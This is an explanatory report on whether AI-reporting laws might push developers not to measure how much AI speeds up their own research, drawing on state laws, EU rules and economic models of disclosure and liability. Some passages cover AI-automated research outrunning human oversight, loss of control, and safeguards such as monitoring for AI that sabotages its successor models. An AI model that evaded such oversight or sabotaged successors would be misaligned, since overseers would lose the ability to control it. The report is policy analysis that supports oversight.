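# Strategic ignorance: would reporting rules lead AI developers not to measure how much AI speeds up their own research?

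## What is research speedup, who must report it, and when is not measuring it strategic?

Strategic ignorance is the choice not to find something out because knowing it would bring duties or costs. Economists and lawyers usually study it in regulated firms. For example, a manufacturer that must report every hazard it discovers in its product has a reason not to test for them. In AI policy, the worry is about research speedup, which is how many times faster a company's AI progress runs than it would without help from AI. At a speedup of 2x, the company makes as much progress in one year as it would in two years without AI.

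The companies that build the most capable AI models already use them to build the next ones, and outsiders increasingly want to know how much this helps. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had proposed in October that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models. A company might prefer not to measure the speedup if a high figure would bring scrutiny, compulsory safeguards or an order to slow down. It is unsettled whether any AI company behaves this way. This section first covers what there is to measure and what companies already have to report.

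### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with people from AI companies, government and academia. It roughly divides AI research between research scientists, who come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide who gets computing power, and research engineers, who write the code for experiments, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. AI helped most with engineering, especially coding. Companies also used language models to filter training data and grade other models' answers on a very large scale. One company employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built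 himself. A machine-learning researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Models have improved a good deal since the workshop.

Saving time on a well-chosen task doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company by as much. Suppose a team improves its model in ten-week cycles, with six weeks spent writing and debugging code and four spent waiting for training runs on a fixed stock of chips. If AI does five of the six weeks of coding almost instantly, the cycle still takes about five weeks.

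Suppose a research cycle used to take ten weeks, six of coding and four of waiting, and AI has cut the coding to one week. AI R&D automation is the share of research and engineering work that AI systems do, which here is five sixths, or 83%, of the work people used to do. The self-reported productivity gain is what staff say AI adds to their own output. The engineers could honestly report being six times as productive, because they finish in one week what used to take six. But the cycle has only shrunk from ten weeks to five, so the research speedup is 2x if each cycle brings as much progress as before. If AI also took over the last week of coding, automation would reach 100% but the speedup would rise only to 2.5x, because the four weeks of waiting would remain.

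AI can also speed up research a lot while automating little of it. For example, a system that did 2% of the work could, in doing so, find a way to train the same model on half the chips. Staff can also be wrong about how much AI speeds them up. Toner and colleagues point to a study in which AI tools slowed software developers down in some cases.

Speedup is the hardest of these to measure because it compares a company's actual pace with the pace it would have had in the same year without AI. Nobody can observe that baseline once the team has stopped working in ten-week cycles. A company can estimate it from its own past pace, from experiments that withhold AI from some staff, or from surveys, but each method has its own errors.

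### Why outsiders care, and how duties became attached to speedup

Toner and colleagues give two reasons for concern. As AI does more of the research, people inside the company understand and supervise less of it. As progress speeds up, regulators, legislators and the public have less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. The gap between the best model inside a company and the best one on sale may also grow, so a great deal could happen before outsiders saw any of it. The workshop's participants disagreed about how likely this is. Some expected rapid progress towards high automation, and others expected a plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data would settle the matter, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Participants broadly agreed that an explosive scenario is possible and worth preparing for.

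Toner and colleagues trace the idea that AI could speed up its own development to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Attaching duties to a measured pace of progress is much more recent. In an early and unusually explicit proposal, the rough research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, Davidson (2025) in effect proposed a speedup threshold, a level of speedup at which a law or a company's own policy requires further safeguards.

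Davidson counts only software progress, meaning better algorithms, data, prompts and tools, and excludes gains from extra chips. If a company has been halving the computing power needed to train a model of given ability every 12 months, and AI shortens that to 4 months, its progress is three times as fast. He regards any AI that can do this as very dangerous. Three halvings in a year make an eightfold gain, about the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, with no additional hardware. Because 3x may be too late to react, he sets the warning threshold at 2x. A company reaches it when it makes three years' worth of progress, at the 2020 to 2023 pace, within 18 months, and AI is plausibly the reason. He thinks the company should then pause development unless it has strong protections, including security that can withstand a hostile state, monitoring for AI that sabotages its successors, and outside sign-off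 on major decisions.

Davidson's measure differs slightly from research speedup as defined above because it compares the present with 2020 to 2023, rather than with an imagined present without AI. He therefore has to ask separately whether AI caused the difference. He expects the answer to be obvious to people inside the company, and suggests randomised trials and staff surveys to show it to others. If the cause is in doubt, he thinks the company should pause, at least temporarily, while it finds out. He also wanted companies to start measuring immediately. Under such a scheme, the company that runs the measurement also faces the consequences of a high result, and Anthropic has since had a version of that arrangement in its own safety policy.

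### What the rules in late 2026 require

A disclosure duty requires a company to report what it knows, so a company that does not know its research speedup has nothing to report. A measurement mandate requires the company to measure by a stated method and report the result. Davidson's call to start measuring is closer to a mandate. The laws that American states have passed are much closer to disclosure duties, and none of them mentions research speedup.

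California acted first, with the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. According to Goodwin's (2025) *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, the governor signed it on September 29, 2025, with effect from January 1, 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, such a company must summarise for the state's emergency agency "any assessment of catastrophic risk" that arises when the company uses its own models internally. Research speedup happens through internal use, so this clause comes closest to covering it.

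One reason it falls short is the definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be that a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's control. If AI tripled the speed of a company's research, that alone would not give the company a catastrophic risk to summarise. The company might reason that speedup makes loss of control more likely and assess it under that heading, but it would not be required to.

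The word "any" matters just as much, because it means the company has to summarise only the assessments that exist. One can argue for a stricter reading, since a schedule of quarterly summaries seems to presuppose that the company is doing assessments, and SB 53 also requires it to publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and manages risk from internal use. The company must then follow that framework or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so if it promised there to measure speedup, it would have to do so. But the company writes the framework and chooses its own thresholds and tests, so a company worried about the result could promise very little.

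Two lawyers, Arnold and Llerena (2026), argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a company must report only when a risk assessment triggers it, and no rule sets minimum requirements for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously. Their argument is about how such laws work, and they name no company that has responded this way. They still support extending reporting to models that companies use only in-house, as long as minimum requirements come with it.

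New York has nearly the same clause as California. Cooley (2026), in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, notes that a 2026 amendment added the internal-use summaries to match California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also covers "any assessment", but companies need the regulator's agreement to report on a schedule other than quarterly, and penalties after a first violation can reach $3 million. The law does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*.

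Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, making the state the first to require a yearly independent audit of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A summary by the Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), confirms that companies must regularly submit summaries of their internal-use assessments in Illinois too. The bill as it stood in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary, and the auditor then reports on the company's compliance and internal controls. The auditor could well find an assessment that the company made but never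 summarised. An assessment that nobody made and no framework promised would not show up as a gap, so the audit does little about companies that do not measure.

The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to measure research speedup. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. Companies can voluntarily use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signatories must evaluate their models for several kinds of risk, including loss of control, and submit the results to the Commission's AI Office. The code lists AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI systems as a possible source of loss of control, so signatories have to examine what their models could do in AI research. That capability is closer to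 AI R&D automation than to speedup, and no provision requires companies to estimate how much faster their own research has become. The Act's duties also apply to models placed on the EU market, so it is uncertain whether they cover models used only in-house.

The newest of these instruments is also the weakest. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories promise to monitor their models' capabilities "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The word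 "like" leaves room for a company to add research acceleration. An outside auditor is to check whether the controls work, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the document establishes no common auditor or single testing method. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the whole text fits on one page and Trump himself called the approach self-policing.

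In November 2026, California's reporting clause was the only one in force among the three state laws, and it could miss speedup entirely. Toner and colleagues had observed in January that the early transparency mandates did not focus on indicators of AI R&D automation, and the laws and promises made since then have not changed that. Federal bills on frontier AI safety were still proposals, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The legal pressure that could make ignorance attractive is therefore mostly still to come, though companies can respond to a duty they expect.

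### When is a missing measurement strategic?

Strategic ignorance here means choosing not to acquire information, or acquiring it only in a weak form, because having it would bring duties or other burdens. The definition depends on motive, so the lack of a speedup figure doesn't by itself show that a company's ignorance is strategic. It is strategic if the company would have made the measurement had the result carried no consequences.

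Concealment differs from not measuring because the company has the information and does not disclose it. A company misreports when it has the information and reports a different figure, which SB 53 partly covers by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Concealment and misreporting both leave evidence that a company that never measured would not have, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an employee who saw the result.

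A decision not to measure because measurement is difficult is harder to distinguish from strategic ignorance. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warned that a proposed federal framework relied on things that do not yet exist, including metrics for recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI. Because the baseline is also missing, a company with good intentions might reasonably decide that any figure it produced would be worthless. A company with bad intentions would also use difficulty as its first excuse. Companies may well have both motives, in which case the question is whether they would have measured if they had not feared the consequences.

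Finally, a company may have no interest in measuring its speedup because no decision depends on the number. The company would buy the same chips and hire the same people at 1.3x as at 1.8x. Not measuring is not strategic in that case, but it leaves the public just as uninformed.

Any of these explanations could account for a missing speedup figure, so an outsider has to look for circumstances that fit one better than the others. If a company measured its speedup for two years and stopped in the quarter when a reporting law took effect, difficulty is a poor explanation, because the task did not become harder that quarter. If it runs elaborate studies of how AI affects its customers' productivity but none of its own, cost is also a weak explanation. Internal documents would be better evidence than either pattern, but they rarely become public without a lawsuit or a whistleblower.

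Four invented cases show where the definition holds up and where it needs help.

Suppose first that a company never commissions a study. Any of the explanations above could apply. If managers priced a study, liked it, and dropped it after a lawyer pointed out that the result would have to go to the state, this is the clearest case of strategic ignorance. If the idea never came up, it is not strategic, because nobody made a choice, but an outsider could not tell the two cases apart.

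A cancelled study is harder to classify. Suppose a company plans a six-month trial, but stops it after the first month's results suggest a speedup well above 2x. If the company withholds those results from a regulator entitled to them, it is concealing information. If it stopped the trial because of those results, it is also being strategically ignorant, because five more months would have produced a firmer estimate. Trials also end early for ordinary reasons, such as a new model that makes the old comparison useless, so the explanation the company gave at the time is important evidence.

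Another case is a survey too coarse to show anything. Suppose a company asks its researchers how much faster AI makes them and offers the answers "not at all", "up to 25%" and "more than 25%". Nearly everybody picks the last one. The company can truthfully report that it surveyed its staff, but it cannot tell 1.3x from 3x. It has also collected only a self-reported productivity gain, which in the ten-week example was three times the real speedup. The words "only in a weak form" bring this case within the definition, but only if the coarseness had a purpose. Rough surveys are a normal way to begin, but this one is suspicious because adding another answer would have taken almost no effort.

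In the last case, the company carries out a proper study and has the results read aloud to its lawyers, with nothing in writing. This is concealment, or preparation for it, rather than strategic ignorance, because the company knows the answer. American law generally attributes to a client what its lawyer learns while acting for it, and attorney-client privilege does not protect the underlying facts. Individuals within the company may still be ignorant. A chief executive who arranges not to be in the room can later say truthfully that she never heard the results, but her ignorance should make little difference to a duty that binds the company.

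### Wilful blindness

Courts already have a doctrine, wilful blindness, for people who deliberately avoid learning a fact. The leading American case is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2011. A Hong Kong company had copied a patented deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. The company argued that it could not be liable for inducing others to infringe a patent it knew nothing about. The Court held that wilful blindness counts as knowledge, but that carelessness and recklessness do not. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning it.

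The cancelled study could meet both conditions, because the company saw the early figures and acted to avoid getting more. The doctrine is much harder to apply to a company that never started measuring. Its managers surely suspect that AI speeds up their research, but without a measurement they may sincerely have no view on whether the speedup exceeds a particular threshold, let alone believe it highly probable. It is also hard to call doing nothing a deliberate action. The doctrine could still matter for a company that avoided the data and then publicly denied any danger, because SB 53 protects mistaken statements about catastrophic risk only if they were reasonable and made in good faith.

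The structure of the state laws is a further obstacle to using wilful blindness. The doctrine lets a court treat a defendant as if it knew a fact, which helps when liability depends on knowledge. California's duty instead depends on having an assessment. Even if a court treated a company as knowing that AI had tripled the speed of its research, the company would still have no assessment to summarise.

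## How can a duty to disclose lead a firm not to find out?

Economists have studied since the early 1980s whether a duty to disclose leads firms to gather less information. Most of their models concern sellers who can test a product before selling it. In these models, firms often test less when they must disclose the results, but the models differ on whether this does any harm, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer.

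### A developer decides whether to measure

Suppose an AI developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its research speedup is high. Knowing the answer is worth $25 million, because the developer could plan its hiring and chip purchases better. Measuring costs $5 million. If the developer has to report a high figure, the safeguards and delays that follow cost it $100 million. Reporting a low figure, or having no figure to report, costs nothing. For now, this example ignores what outsiders infer when a developer reports nothing.

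With no duty to report, measuring is worth 25 − 5 = 20, so the developer measures. Under a disclosure duty, measuring also brings a 40% chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 40. Measuring is then worth 20 − 40 = −20 and not measuring is worth 0, so the developer doesn't measure.

Measuring is worth less to a developer that already expects a high figure. If the chance of a high figure is 90%, measuring is worth 20 − 90 = −70, whereas at 10% it is worth 20 − 10 = 10. The developer gains from measuring only if the chance is below 20%. The regulator therefore receives figures from developers that expect to be under the threshold and none from those that are probably over it, so the incentive not to measure is strongest when the figure matters most. The example probably understates this effect, because it fixes the value of knowing at 25, and a developer that is already 90% sure has less to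 learn.

Without the duty, a developer that knows the high figure can keep it from the regulator but still act on it, for example by tightening its security. If the duty leads the developer not to measure, nobody knows the figure, so the developer can't act on it either.

### Why a duty can make ignorance believable

Staying silent is risky for a seller if buyers are sure that she knows the truth. *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information* (Golding, 1982) sets out an argument for this by the economist Grossman. Suppose that products range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, that every firm knows its own quality and can prove it, and that buyers pay for the quality they expect. If every firm keeps quiet, buyers assume an average of 50, so the firms above 50 gain by publishing. Buyers then know that the silent firms average 25, so the firms above 25 publish too, and so on down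 to the worst product, until buyers know the quality of every product without any duty to disclose.

This argument fails if some firms don't know their products' quality. In Golding's own model, a test is sometimes inconclusive, and buyers can't tell an inconclusive test from a hidden result. If a quarter of tests are inconclusive, his equations imply that firms hide every result below about 33. Half of all products then sell as "quality unknown", though firms know the quality of half of those. Golding remarked that a firm can always claim it never ran the test, and that buyers or the government will rarely catch the lie.

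In Matthews and Postlewaite's *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), a seller decides whether to test her product and, if the law doesn't require disclosure, whether to publish the results. Buyers decide what to pay without seeing whether she tested. Paradoxically, the seller fails to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

Testing is free in this model, as Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, and the paradox depends on that. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers reason that a silent seller probably tested, since it was free, and disliked the result. She can't persuade them otherwise, so she tests and publishes. If disclosure is mandatory, buyers believe that a silent seller hasn't tested, because she would have had to publish the result, and they treat her product as average.

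A reporting law could do the same for an AI company. Outsiders might otherwise guess that a company with no published speedup figure is hiding a high one, but under the law the company can truthfully answer that it has complied and has no figure.

Matthews and Postlewaite find that ignorance isn't always bad. If a seller can learn a product's quality only after deciding how much to produce, the information can't improve production, and under some conditions buyers and sellers both prefer that buyers stay uninformed. Research speedup is different, because a company that learned early that its speedup was large could still add safeguards or slow down.

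### When finding out costs money

*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) models a seller who must pay to learn more about what she owns. She starts out knowing no more than buyers do, and first decides whether to investigate. Depending on the rule, she then must disclose what she found or may choose whether to, and she sells. Buyers can't see whether she investigated. She has all the bargaining power, so she can charge a buyer the full value of what she sells.

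Bar-Gill and Porat use the example of a house that may have water beneath it. Suppose the house is worth 100 if it is dry and 60 if it isn't, with equal odds. A survey costs 5, and its result wouldn't change how anyone uses the house. If the owner must disclose the survey, she gets 100 or 60, which averages 80, and nets 75 after paying the surveyor. She would get 80 without a survey, so she doesn't commission one. This is the right decision, because the survey would cost 5 and wouldn't lead to any better use of the house.

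If disclosure is voluntary, the owner can publish a good report and withhold a bad one. A house with no report sells for at most 80. A survey costs 5 and half the time raises the price to 100, so the average gain is at least 10. Every owner therefore hires a surveyor, and buyers learn that a house without a report has a water problem. After paying for the survey, owners end up with 75 on average, compared with 80 if nobody had surveyed. Shavell concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to acquire information.

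Now suppose the survey is useful because a buyer who knows the house is dry can safely build an extension that makes it worth 130. Even with mandatory disclosure, an owner who surveys now gets 95 on average, or 90 after the surveyor's fee, compared with 80 if she doesn't survey. She pays the whole cost of the survey and collects the whole benefit, so she surveys exactly when it is worthwhile. In Shavell's model, a duty to disclose makes sellers investigate less, which brings them down to the right amount.

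Shavell found that buyers, unlike sellers, may need the freedom to keep silent about what they learn, or they won't look for information at all. Suppose a mining company is deciding whether to survey a farm before making an offer. If it had to tell the farmer about any ore it found, it would pay the full price of the ore and never recover the cost of the survey, so it wouldn't survey.

The good result for sellers assumes that the owner starts out knowing no more than the buyer. Bar-Gill and Porat drop that assumption. An owner who has lived in the house for ten years may already suspect water damage. If bad news is the most useful kind, because someone can then repair the damage, a duty to disclose gives owners the wrong incentives. Owners of the most worrying houses skip the survey so that buyers will assume their houses are average, while owners of better houses pay for unneeded surveys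 to distinguish theirs from the worrying ones. Similarly, the developer that was 90% sure of a high speedup had the strongest reason not to measure.

Voluntary disclosure would lead more of the owners who suspect a problem to investigate, but a bad report that an owner keeps private doesn't by itself lead to repairs. Bar-Gill and Porat find that voluntary disclosure does better if the seller can act on the report before the sale, or if buyers grow suspicious enough to pay for repairs without seeing it. They also consider requiring disclosure only after the contract is signed, which gives sellers a stronger incentive to investigate than ordinary mandatory disclosure but a weaker one than voluntary disclosure.

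### Product risks

In Shavell's model, sellers keep the whole benefit of what they learn. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies firms that can't keep all of it, because each charges all its customers the same price and some of them would have paid more. Each firm sells a product that causes an unknown amount of harm. The firm knows what it would cost to find out how much, and this cost varies between firms. It decides whether to pay to find out, then whether to publish the result if the law allows a choice, and then what price to charge. Consumers then decide whether to buy. They know how harmful products are in general, but they can't see how harmful this one is, whether the firm knows, or what finding out would have cost.

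Suppose half of all products are harmless and half do 8 worth of harm to each buyer. The buyer who values the product most values it at 10 more than it costs to make, and the other buyers' valuations are spread evenly below that. At its most profitable price, a firm earns 25 if buyers know the product is harmless, 1 if they know it is harmful, and 9 if they expect the average harm of 4.

Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns either 25 or 1, an average of 13. That is 4 more than the 9 it earns without testing, because it can set its price according to the result. It therefore tests if testing costs less than 4.

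Under voluntary disclosure, testing is worth more to the firm. If the news is bad, the firm can keep quiet and sell alongside firms that never tested, so it earns more than 1. A firm that doesn't test also earns less than 9, because buyers suspect it of hiding something. If testing costs are spread evenly from 0 to about 19.6, the two rules lead to these outcomes:

| | Voluntary disclosure | Mandatory disclosure |
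|---|---|---|
| Firms that test | 50% | 20% |
| Products that buyers know are harmless | 25% | 10% |
| Products that buyers know are harmful | 0% | 10% |
| Products that only the firm knows are harmful | 25% | 0% |
| Products that nobody has tested | 50% | 80% |
| Net benefit to society per product | 13.1 | 14.3 |

The last row is the products' total value to buyers minus production costs, harm and the cost of testing. This total is higher under mandatory disclosure, even though far fewer firms test. The firms that test only because they can keep quiet pay a lot for their tests, and buyers never learn about the bad results.

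Suppose instead that every firm can test for 4.5. A duty to disclose then leaves buyers knowing less than they would without it. Under mandatory disclosure no firm tests, because testing brings in only 4, and the net benefit is 13.5 per product. Under voluntary disclosure every firm tests, and since buyers know this, they treat silence as bad news. Buyers are then fully informed, and the net benefit is 15 after the cost of the tests.

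Polinsky and Shavell prove that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better, and they say they found no appealing way to describe when each is. The argument for voluntary disclosure is that firms usually capture too little of the benefit of information. If demand is a straight line, as in the example, firms under mandatory disclosure capture exactly half of the information's value to society. Letting them hide bad news indirectly gives them more incentive to gather information.

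The choice of disclosure rule makes no difference under strict liability, where a firm must pay for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers know they will be fully compensated, so they don't care how risky the product is, and the firm loses no sales by disclosing bad news. It still has a reason to test, because it wants its price to reflect the harm it will have to pay for. In the example, testing is worth 4 to the firm under either disclosure rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless. Firms therefore take enough care to avoid liability, buyers bear the harm, and the two disclosure rules differ as before.

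This equivalence is unlikely to hold for research speedup, because it requires that the firm can pay for all the harm and that the people harmed are its customers. An AI company whose fast research led to a disaster might owe far more than it could pay, and most of the victims might not be its customers.

### Choosing how much to find out

A developer can also choose how much research to do. Henry (2009), in *Disclosure of research results*, studied someone who makes that choice and can then show only the flattering results. If readers can't see how much research was done, they treat missing results as bad ones. For example, if a regulator expects ten studies and a company submits seven, the regulator assumes that the other three went badly, so the company does better to run all ten and submit them all.

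In Henry's model, readers cannot see how much research the researcher does. The researcher does more than if they could, publishes everything and ends up worse off as a result. Under a mandatory disclosure rule, readers could assume that a missing study never took place, so there would be less pressure to run it. The rule can therefore do harm, because the extra research can benefit other people. Mandatory disclosure is more attractive in the cases Henry identifies where the researcher does hold evidence back.

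This pressure depends on readers knowing roughly how much research to expect. Readers of drug research know what a normal set of trials looks like, but nobody has a settled idea of how many speedup studies an AI company should run in a year, so a missing study would raise little suspicion.

*Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) models a drug company deciding whether to run a single trial of its product. The trial costs money and may be inconclusive, and the company can hide the result but can't forge one. Without any rules, companies in the model publish good results and hide bad ones, which matches what researchers have found in practice. The paper cites a review of antidepressant trials in which 36 of the 37 trials that the US Food and Drug Administration judged positive were published, but only 3 of the 36 that it judged negative or questionable.

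They then tried two remedies, a compulsory registry of all trials and a voluntary database of results. The registry alone doesn't stop companies hiding bad results, and it deters some trials because a company can no longer pretend that a failed trial never happened. Adding the database leads companies to disclose all their results, but they run fewer trials.

If doctors are sceptical enough to treat silence as a sign of a bad result, the best policy is the database without the registry. A company that reports nothing already looks as if it has failed a trial, so it has less to lose by running one. If doctors take silence at face value, society has to choose between more trials and better information about fewer trials. Dahm and colleagues lean towards better information, with reservations. This suggests that a public register of planned speedup measurements could discourage developers from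 planning any.

In that model the quality of the trial is fixed, but a developer can choose a worse one. Suppose the earlier developer, with a 40% chance of a high speedup, can also run a rough staff survey that costs 2, gives it knowledge worth 10, and is too blunt to produce a figure that counts as high. Under the disclosure duty, the survey is worth 8, a proper study is worth −20 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the developer runs the survey. Without the duty, it would have run the proper study, which was worth 20, so the duty leads to a weaker measurement rather than none.

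DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design*, concluded that when sellers choose what a test will reveal, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. Even a rule that requires a test can leave much unmeasured. Polinsky and Shavell noted that American bicycle makers had to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and that mattress makers had to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke.

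A developer might also run an informal pilot before deciding whether to do the full study. Suppose the pilot moves its estimated chance of a high speedup from 40% to either 70% or 10%, with equal odds. At 70%, the full study is worth 20 − 70 = −50, and the developer drops it. At 10%, the study is worth 20 − 10 = 10, and the developer completes it. If many developers did this, only one in ten completed studies would find a high speedup, although four in ten developers had one. A regulator who read only the completed studies would badly underestimate how common high speedups were.

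This trick works only if the developer doesn't have to report the pilot. Read broadly, a clause like California's "any assessment" would cover pilots, but that might also discourage developers from running them.

### Do the assumptions hold for an AI developer?

Golding warned that results from models like his are quite sensitive to their assumptions, and that policymakers should check how realistic those assumptions are before acting on the results. In the example, the developer's incentive to stay ignorant depends on its ignorance being believable and costing nothing, and on its being able to run its business without the figure.

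An AI company can't plausibly claim to know nothing about its speedup. Bar-Gill and Porat limit their analysis to information that people acquire deliberately, but companies get plenty of evidence about speedup without looking for it, from code records, logs of model use and the dates when training runs finish. A researcher may also time her own experiments without asking the company's lawyers. A duty to disclose doesn't prevent the company from getting this evidence, though the company might stop keeping it. The company could much more plausibly claim that it has never turned the evidence into a single estimate, such as 2.3x, which is what a speedup threshold would depend on.

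Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify a firm's ignorance, because an auditor can't establish what the firm doesn't know. They also assume that the state has some chance of finding out whether a firm is ignorant, since it can subpoena documents and question people under oath. They admit that these assumptions are in some tension. The state could ask an AI company whether it had measured its speedup. Asking might expose a company that had hidden a figure, but one that had avoided measuring could truthfully answer no.

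Instead of not measuring, a developer could measure and hide a high figure. In the developer's example, suppose that hiding it costs $300 million if the regulator discovers it. If the chance of discovery is 10%, hiding costs $30 million on average and reporting costs $100 million, so the developer would hide the figure. Measuring is then worth 20 − 0.4 × 30 = $8 million, so it measures. If the chance of discovery is 50%, hiding costs $150 million on average, so the developer would rather report. Measuring is then worth −$20 million again, so it doesn't measure.

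In this example, the firm therefore conceals what it finds when enforcement is weak and avoids finding out when enforcement is strong. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, found the same trade-off in a more general model, where stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also makes firms search for less information. In an earlier version (2016), they noted that a higher chance of detection might not help even if the extra monitoring were free.

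This is a reason to doubt that current American laws would make companies avoid measuring. If the only penalty for being caught were a single fine of $1 million, California's maximum per violation, a developer in the example could measure, hide a high figure and still be at least 19.6 better off than if it had never measured. Bad publicity and lawsuits would add to the penalty, and whether the developer would do better not to measure would depend on how much they added.

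The example also assumes that a developer loses nothing by having no figure. In the market models, buyers assume that an untested product is average or worse, so a firm that doesn't test gives up the higher price that a good result would bring. Suppose a regulator treated an unmeasured developer as average and required safeguards costing 40. Measuring would still leave the developer at −20, but not measuring would leave it at −40, so it would measure. A worst-case presumption, which treats an unmeasured speedup as high, would give it an even stronger reason to measure. The developer in the example avoids measuring because it loses nothing by having no figure to report, and a duty to disclose doesn't change that by itself. The 100 that it loses by reporting is also uncertain, since a high figure might impress investors.

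The hardest quantity to estimate is how much the speedup figure is worth to the developer. With a 40% chance of a high speedup, the developer measures despite the duty to disclose if knowing the figure is worth more than 45. With a 90% chance, knowing it has to be worth more than 95. A company spending billions of dollars on chips might well value the figure that highly if it used the figure to decide how many chips to buy.

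However, a developer may make that decision nearly as well with cheaper, cruder information, such as how much code its models write or what its engineers say about their own output. Suppose this information already provides 15 of the 25. A proper study then adds only 10 and costs 5, so its net value is 5 without the duty to disclose. With the duty, the developer would run the study only if the chance of a high speedup was below 5%.

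## Do liability and penalties make firms look harder or look away?

So far, this report has mostly considered how firms decide what to tell their customers. A developer under a reporting law also answers to a state agency that can fine it, and because the agency sees little of what happens inside the company, the developer has to monitor itself. Economists and lawyers, who have studied this situation mainly for corporate crime and pollution, found that heavier penalties can make a firm look less carefully for its own problems, because what it finds may be used as evidence against it.

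### Monitoring that produces evidence

American law generally holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit on the job, even if they disobeyed orders. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that this can backfire, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, developed the argument. Suppose a securities firm records its brokers' phone calls to catch fraud. Brokers who expect to be monitored commit less fraud, so the firm is liable for fewer offences. But the recordings also help prosecutors discover and prove the frauds that still happen. Arlen and Kraakman call the reduction in offences the deterrent effect, and the greater risk of punishment for the remaining offences the liability enhancement effect.

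In their example, if the firm doesn't monitor its employees, five of them break the law and the government detects each offence with a probability of one in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If it monitors, only three break the law, but the government detects each offence with a probability of one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The firm therefore doesn't monitor, and raising the fine gives it more reason not to. At $1 million per offence, monitoring adds $500,000 to its expected fines, and at $10 million it adds $5 million.

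The firm monitors only if monitoring reduces its expected fines by more than it costs. Suppose monitoring cuts the number of offences from five to two and raises the chance of detecting each one from one in five to one in three. The expected number of fines then falls from one to two thirds, so a higher fine encourages monitoring, but the fine has to be very high. If each offence does $1 million of harm and one in three is detected, a fine of $3 million makes the firm pay for that harm on average. Preventing three offences is worth $3 million to society, but it saves the firm only $1 million in expected fines. To make the firm willing to spend $3 million on monitoring, the fine would have to be $9 million. The firm would then expect to pay $3 million for every offence that did $1 million of harm, so it would spend too much on other precautions and cut back on useful business.

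Arlen and Kraakman's argument requires only some chance that the government will see what the firm finds. Prosecutors can subpoena a company's records, and American companies can't withhold them by claiming a right against self-incrimination. Employees may also come forward.

Arlen and Kraakman would make the penalty depend on whether the firm monitored. If a firm owes nothing when it monitors properly, and expects fines of twice the cost of monitoring when it doesn't, it will monitor, because its findings can no longer expose it to a penalty. Courts have to know what counts as proper monitoring, but Arlen and Kraakman think that even a badly specified duty will produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability, as in their first example, may produce none. But a firm that has done its monitoring pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no reason to do less of a risky activity. They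 therefore prefer a high penalty that the state reduces, but doesn't cancel, for firms that monitor and report.

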